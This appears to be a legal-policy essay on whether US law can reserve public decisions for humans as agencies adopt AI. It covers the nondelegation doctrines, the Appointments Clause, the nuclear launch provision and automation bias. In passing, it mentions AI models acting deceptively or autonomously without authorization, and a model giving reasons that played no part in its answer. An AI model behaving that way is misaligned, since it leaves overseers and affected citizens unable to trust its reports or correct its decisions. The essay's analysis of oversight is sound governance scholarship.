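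Defenders of automation sometimes compare a model to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, not explain how it works. The comparison holds where somebody can check the reading another way, such as with a second thermometer. For a question like whether someone is "unable to work", the usual check is another official's judgment, and the model may have been trained on similar judgments. Even so, a court that accepted Bell's objection would tell the agency to give better reasons, not to have a human make the decision.

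Misalignment is a gap between what a system does and what the people responsible for it wanted. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analyze it with principal-agent theory, which studies how someone who delegates a task can control whoever carries it out. In the usual version, agents neglect the task because they have their own interests. Wuttke and colleagues point out that an AI system can depart from its instructions without any such interest, because of biased data or a badly specified goal.

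This weakens the argument that a machine without self-interest is safe, although courts treat error and conflict of interest as different problems. Newer systems also make it less certain that people fully control the goal. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, counts "deceptive behavior" and "unauthorized autonomous action" by a model among the AI incidents it covers. Coglianese and Lehr could say in 2017 that algorithms are not completely outside human control, but an agency now has to test that claim for any particular system.

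Existing law can handle the supplier's interests more easily. Coglianese and Lai's argument depends on the people who run the algorithm being responsible and on active government oversight. Without those conditions, a company that profits from refusals could set a threshold that suits it, and the program would apply that threshold even though the program has no interests of its own. But the company is a private body, so a court can apply the subordination test to it without extending any doctrine. Wuttke and colleagues add that agencies often have to accept a vendor's standard product and terms, which makes oversight harder in practice.

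If the agency builds and runs the program itself, no private party receives power. To apply the private nondelegation doctrine, a court would first have to hold that software can receive power. The humanities grants ruling treated ChatGPT as the government's instrument, which suggests that software cannot.

### Whether an AI could hold an office

A different argument relies on the Appointments Clause, which requires the President to appoint officers of the United States with the Senate's consent, although Congress may let the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint "inferior" officers. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in its opinion *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) that a person needs such an appointment only if they hold a continuing position in the federal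 government and exercise "significant authority" under federal law.

A position is more likely to be continuing if its duties would remain when someone else took it over. In 1890, by contrast, the Supreme Court held that a merchant whom the government had picked to value goods in one customs dispute was not an officer. The leading recent case on significant authority is *Lucia v. SEC* (2018). The Court held that the judges who heard cases inside the Securities and Exchange Commission were officers because they took testimony, ruled on evidence and issued decisions that could become final. Commission staff had chosen the judge in Lucia's case, so Lucia was entitled to a new hearing before someone else.

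If the Commission replaced those judges with software, a person who lost a case could argue that the decision was invalid because only an appointed officer may exercise this authority and nobody can appoint a program. This argument is more promising than either nondelegation doctrine as a way to reserve a function for humans, because it does not depend on the software's accuracy and the person affected could raise it in court.

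The Commission would have two answers. First, the test is about individuals who occupy positions, and a program occupies none. Second, the commissioners are properly appointed, and they could say that they decide the cases with the program's help. Gelblum's *Distinguishing Administrative Delegations from Constitutional Offices* argues similarly that delegation to career civil servants does not trigger the Clause when they act merely as agents of a properly appointed officer.

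The second answer works only if the commissioners can overrule the program. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause*, an inferior officer is someone whose work a principal officer directs and supervises "at some level". In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found a violation because no superior could review the decisions of certain patent judges. It cured the violation by letting the agency's director review them, but did not require the director to review every one. On that reasoning, the Clause could probably stop software from making an unreviewable decision in an important federal case, but it would not stop software from writing nearly all the decisions.

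The Clause might not apply if a private company ran the software, because the Office of Legal Counsel reads it as covering only positions within the government. Private bodies would instead be subject to the subordination test.

### Rookard's "inherently human functions"

Because courts have limited room to act, Rookard asks Congress and the executive branch to do so. Rookard's 2026 proposal would adapt the contractor rule by designating some work as "inherently human functions" that agencies could not delegate to algorithms. In Loyola University's *Professor Rookard Focuses on Algorithmic Governance in Recent Law Review Articles* (2026), Rookard explains that earlier writing on government algorithms had not looked closely enough at how they relate to the use of private companies for public work.

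The proposal departs from the contractor rule in most other respects.

| | Contractor rule | Rookard's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do the work | A federal employee | A human |
| Main test | How closely the work is tied to the public interest | Whether automation could cause lasting harm to people's well-being that is difficult to remedy |
| Who fills in the details | Mainly the White House and procurement officials | A bottom-up process that gives priority to the groups most directly affected |
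| Who enforces it | Mostly the agency itself | Agency ombuds offices, inspectors general and private lawsuits |
| Whether an injured person can sue | No | Yes, if inappropriate automation directly harmed them |

The change of test moves the boundary in both directions. Drafting testimony to Congress is inherently governmental, but it's hard to see how a machine's draft would do lasting harm to anyone's well-being. Contractors may detain prisoners, but a program that decided which prisoners to isolate could do serious and permanent harm.

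The bottom-up process addresses a real weakness, because the officials who buy the software may not know which mistakes are hard to undo, and people who have been through a benefits appeal do. But the affected groups won't always agree. Some claimants would accept a machine's decision to get an answer tomorrow, while others would wait months for a person to decide.

Each form of enforcement would serve a different purpose. An ombuds office, which handles complaints within an agency, could help someone who cannot afford a lawyer. An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can examine a whole system, not just one person's case. But a president can remove inspectors general, as President Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025, so the right to sue matters. People could use that right only if agencies told them that software was involved in the decision.

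Refusing asylum falls clearly within the definition. If the government wrongly refuses a claim and deports the applicant to a country where they face torture, no later ruling can reliably repair the harm. Loyola University reports that Rookard's next article also warns against using AI to sort people into rigid categories for decisions on asylum, immigration detention and health care. The designation would still have to address AI used in supporting work, such as translation. If the software gets a date wrong, a truthful applicant may seem to be lying, even though a human officer hears the case.

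It is unclear whether the decision on the claim of the worker with the damaged spine should be reserved for a human. The agency can correct a wrong refusal by paying later, but the worker may lose their home during a year of appeals, and the late payment will not bring it back. The answer seems to depend on how the agency handles appeals, since there would be much less reason to reserve the first decision if the agency kept paying people until a human had heard their appeal. A wrong approval costs public money but does not injure the claimant. "Deciding disability claims" is therefore too broad a category to reserve, and a sensible rule might cover only refusals.

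### Caputo's lessons from expert agencies

Caputo starts from a different problem. Companies and regulators already use AI to help govern AI, and these systems may come to understand the subject better than the people in charge. Legislatures and courts have long had this problem with expert agencies, which know more than their overseers and sometimes drift from their purpose. Caputo therefore looks to administrative law for methods of keeping control, rather than asking whether it forbids the delegation.

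One method is to limit the grant of power. Courts require an intelligible principle and, for "major questions" of great importance, very explicit authority from Congress. By analogy, Caputo suggests that people might keep certain choices, such as the thresholds at which an AI risk counts as critical and the military's use of autonomous AI. They would keep these choices only in part, because AI systems could still design the rules under "significant human instruction and oversight".

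Courts can also review how a decision was made when its substance is too technical for them to judge. A judge who cannot tell whether a pollution limit is right can still ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not ones it invented afterwards. Caputo would apply the same test to AI systems and have them take public comments into account. Researchers may also be able to inspect a model's internal workings or monitor its written reasoning, which could reveal more than a court learns about an agency.

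In one of Caputo's examples, an AI company has to decide when a system needs a full risk evaluation. An AI following clear instructions could do the research and propose a threshold, which an accountable person would accept or reject. In another example, an AI allocates the company's limited red-teaming effort, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Humans would sign off only on very large shifts in the allocation.

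Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that the comparison often fails. Judicial review disciplines agencies because courts are independent of them and can set their decisions aside. A company that instructs its own AI and then reviews the result has no such outside check, which seems an especially important difference. The requirement to give true reasons is also harder to enforce against a language model, which can write a convincing explanation that played no part in producing its answer.

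### The Non-Delegable Core

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, would draw a firmer line. The last of their ten principles for digital government describes a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that governments cannot legitimately delegate to algorithms, however capable the algorithms become. A decision belongs to the core if it does any of the following:

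- determines fundamental rights
- exercises coercive power
- has irreversible consequences
- requires moral judgment in context that nobody can fully specify beforehand

For these decisions a human must be present "in the act of deciding". Supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough. Engin and colleagues argue that legitimate authority needs somebody whom the public can sanction or remove, and that a program cannot bear responsibility in this way. They leave open whether people make better decisions. Harel and Perl reach a similar conclusion, arguing that an algorithm's decision cannot count as a public one.

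Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that humans still decide because they wrote the rules. They reply that the core consists of cases the rules could not foresee. The second is that another AI could check the first one. They reply that this makes the chain of authority longer without ending it in a person. The third, from Coglianese and Lehr, is that a good algorithm can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. Engin and colleagues concede this, but reply that it improves the output without making anyone answerable for it.

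The last reply assumes that people answer only for decisions they made personally, which courts have not required. In the humanities grants case, the government had to answer for ChatGPT's labels even though no official had reasoned about most of them. Engin and colleagues could respond that an official who answers for choosing a tool has not answered for judging a particular person. This objection may be morally important in a child protection case, but it is less persuasive for a parking fine.

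The criteria are also very broad. A speed camera that issues fines automatically exercises coercive power, so the criteria, read literally, would place it in the core. Engin and colleagues probably do not intend this, and they leave drawing the boundary in fields such as immigration and welfare to later work.

The principle covers patterns as well as single decisions. A single choice about which posts a social media feed shows may matter little, but millions of them can narrow what the public gets to read. For such patterns, Engin and colleagues want an institution that continuously monitors the overall effect and has the power to correct it, rather than a human at every decision.

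### Human control of nuclear weapons

US law already reserves a role for humans in the use of nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, says it is US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The safeguards include "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

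The section has little legal force. Its heading labels it a "Sense of Congress", and its operative part states a policy using "should". It contains no prohibition, penalty or means of enforcement. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as ensuring that final authorization stays under human control. "Ensuring" is too strong, because the section only tells the armed forces what Congress expects.

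The enacted wording also covers less than one of the alternatives. In July 2024 Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues submitted an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record as *SA 3035* (2024), that would have made it policy to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions. The enacted text covers executing those decisions but not informing them, and another part of the section supports the considered use of AI in early warning networks. A machine might therefore supply the report of an attack to which the President has a few minutes to respond, even though the President would make the decision and people would carry it out.

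Section 3 of Gillibrand's 2026 bill would add enforceable procedures. Before the military could deploy AI to select nuclear targets or carry out a launch, a senior official would have to approve it in writing, after confirming that the department had tested the system, completed a legal review and given operators a way to override it. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. The section would regulate such a system more tightly than current law, but it would not reserve the launch for a human, because the official could approve the system if it met these conditions.

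The decision to use nuclear weapons is about the easiest one to reserve for humans, because it is rare and irreversible and a single known person makes it. If Congress settled for a policy statement even here, it may be hard to persuade lawmakers to pass a binding rule that reserves decisions on millions of benefit claims.

### Vague lists and lost accuracy

A new category could easily prove as vague as the contractor rule. Rookard acknowledges that rule's shortcomings but still thinks the model is worth adapting. "Lasting harm" is more concrete than "intimately related to the public interest", but its meaning is still open to considerable dispute, as the disability claim shows. A legislature can avoid most of the vagueness by naming the decision and the person who must make it, as Italy's AI law does for judges. However, such a list does not protect people whose cases its drafters overlooked.

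Reserving decisions for humans can also make them worse. Coglianese and Lai cite research estimating that machine learning could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Another study estimated that it could help environmental inspectors find up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules. Officials also differ markedly from one another in their decisions on disability benefits.

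The inspection result is a weak objection because choosing where to inspect does not decide anything against the factory owner. Bail is the hard case because it involves both liberty and coercion, which places it in the Non-Delegable Core, and the estimated benefit of automating it is large. If the estimate is right, leaving bail decisions to unaided judges means jailing people unnecessarily.

One compromise is to let judges see the algorithm's advice. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of this approach in Dane County, Wisconsin. In nearly 1,900 cases, chance determined whether the judge received a risk score and its recommendation before deciding on cash bail. The recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and following them automatically would have produced worse results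 than leaving the judge to decide. The tool was a simple points system, so a more sophisticated model might do better. Still, the trial is a reason not to expect the 42% estimate, which comes from applying a model to past cases, to hold in practice.

### Whether human approval becomes empty

A rule that reserves decisions for humans achieves little if the humans approve whatever the machine recommends. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

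These readers had the image in front of them and were free to disagree, which is what matters under *Consumers' Research*. The experiment suggests that this freedom is a poor predictor of whether a reviewer will catch a mistake, and that experience helps but does not solve the problem.

The difficulty also arises with human advisers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants decided a hypothetical case after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. A district officer might therefore defer just as readily to a medical adviser. But the participants, with one hypothetical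 case to consider, were under much less pressure than an officer who has four hours for 70 files.

Engin and colleagues accept that even a well-designed institution depends on a culture in which staff challenge the software, but they do not specify how to create one. An agency can make reviewers record their own view before they see the software's recommendation. It can also plant errors. Airport scanners sometimes insert the image of a fake weapon into a picture of a real bag to check that the screener is paying attention, and a benefits agency could similarly mix a few deliberately wrong recommendations into each officer's files. Catching nine out of ten would suggest that officers were checking recommendations before approving them, while catching only one would show that the software was in effect making the decisions. A claimant's lawyer could ask for these figures.

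### Gradual reliance on advice

A ban on delegation usually applies to a transfer of power, such as a contract, an order or a program that issues decisions by itself. Officials may come to rely on advice without any such transfer. Suppose that officers at the disability agency change 20% of the software's recommendations in its first year and 2% in its fifth. Nobody has delegated anything in that time, but some experienced officers may have retired, leaving colleagues who have never assessed a claim without the software.

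Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success". A system saves time, so the agency uses it more and employs fewer people who can do the work. By the time the system's defects become clear, the agency may be unable to take the work back. In a survey experiment in Britain, they also gave people descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions with or without AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the descriptions said that decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge, both trust and sense of control fell sharply. The experiment measured reactions to short descriptions, so it cannot show how dependence develops inside an agency.

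A rule on formal delegation would miss most of an officer's growing reliance on AI, because even in the fifth year of using it the officer still signs, can still refuse and still holds the power. The SCHUFA test would come closer, because it depends on how heavily the decision-maker draws on the score, but a court would apply it to a dispute only after the reliance had developed. Engin and colleagues write that "deference in governing decisions is delegation by another name". That describes the problem well, but there is nothing wrong with accepting advice that is usually right, so an agency would need to know how much deference is too much.

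The contractor rules offer a more useful test for critical functions, which is whether the agency keeps enough skilled employees to continue the work if the contractor fails. Congress could apply the same test to software. For example, it could require an agency to decide a random sample of claims each year without the program, compare the results and report how long the work took. This would cost money and delay some claims, but it would show whether the agency could still do the job, and it would keep some officers in practice.
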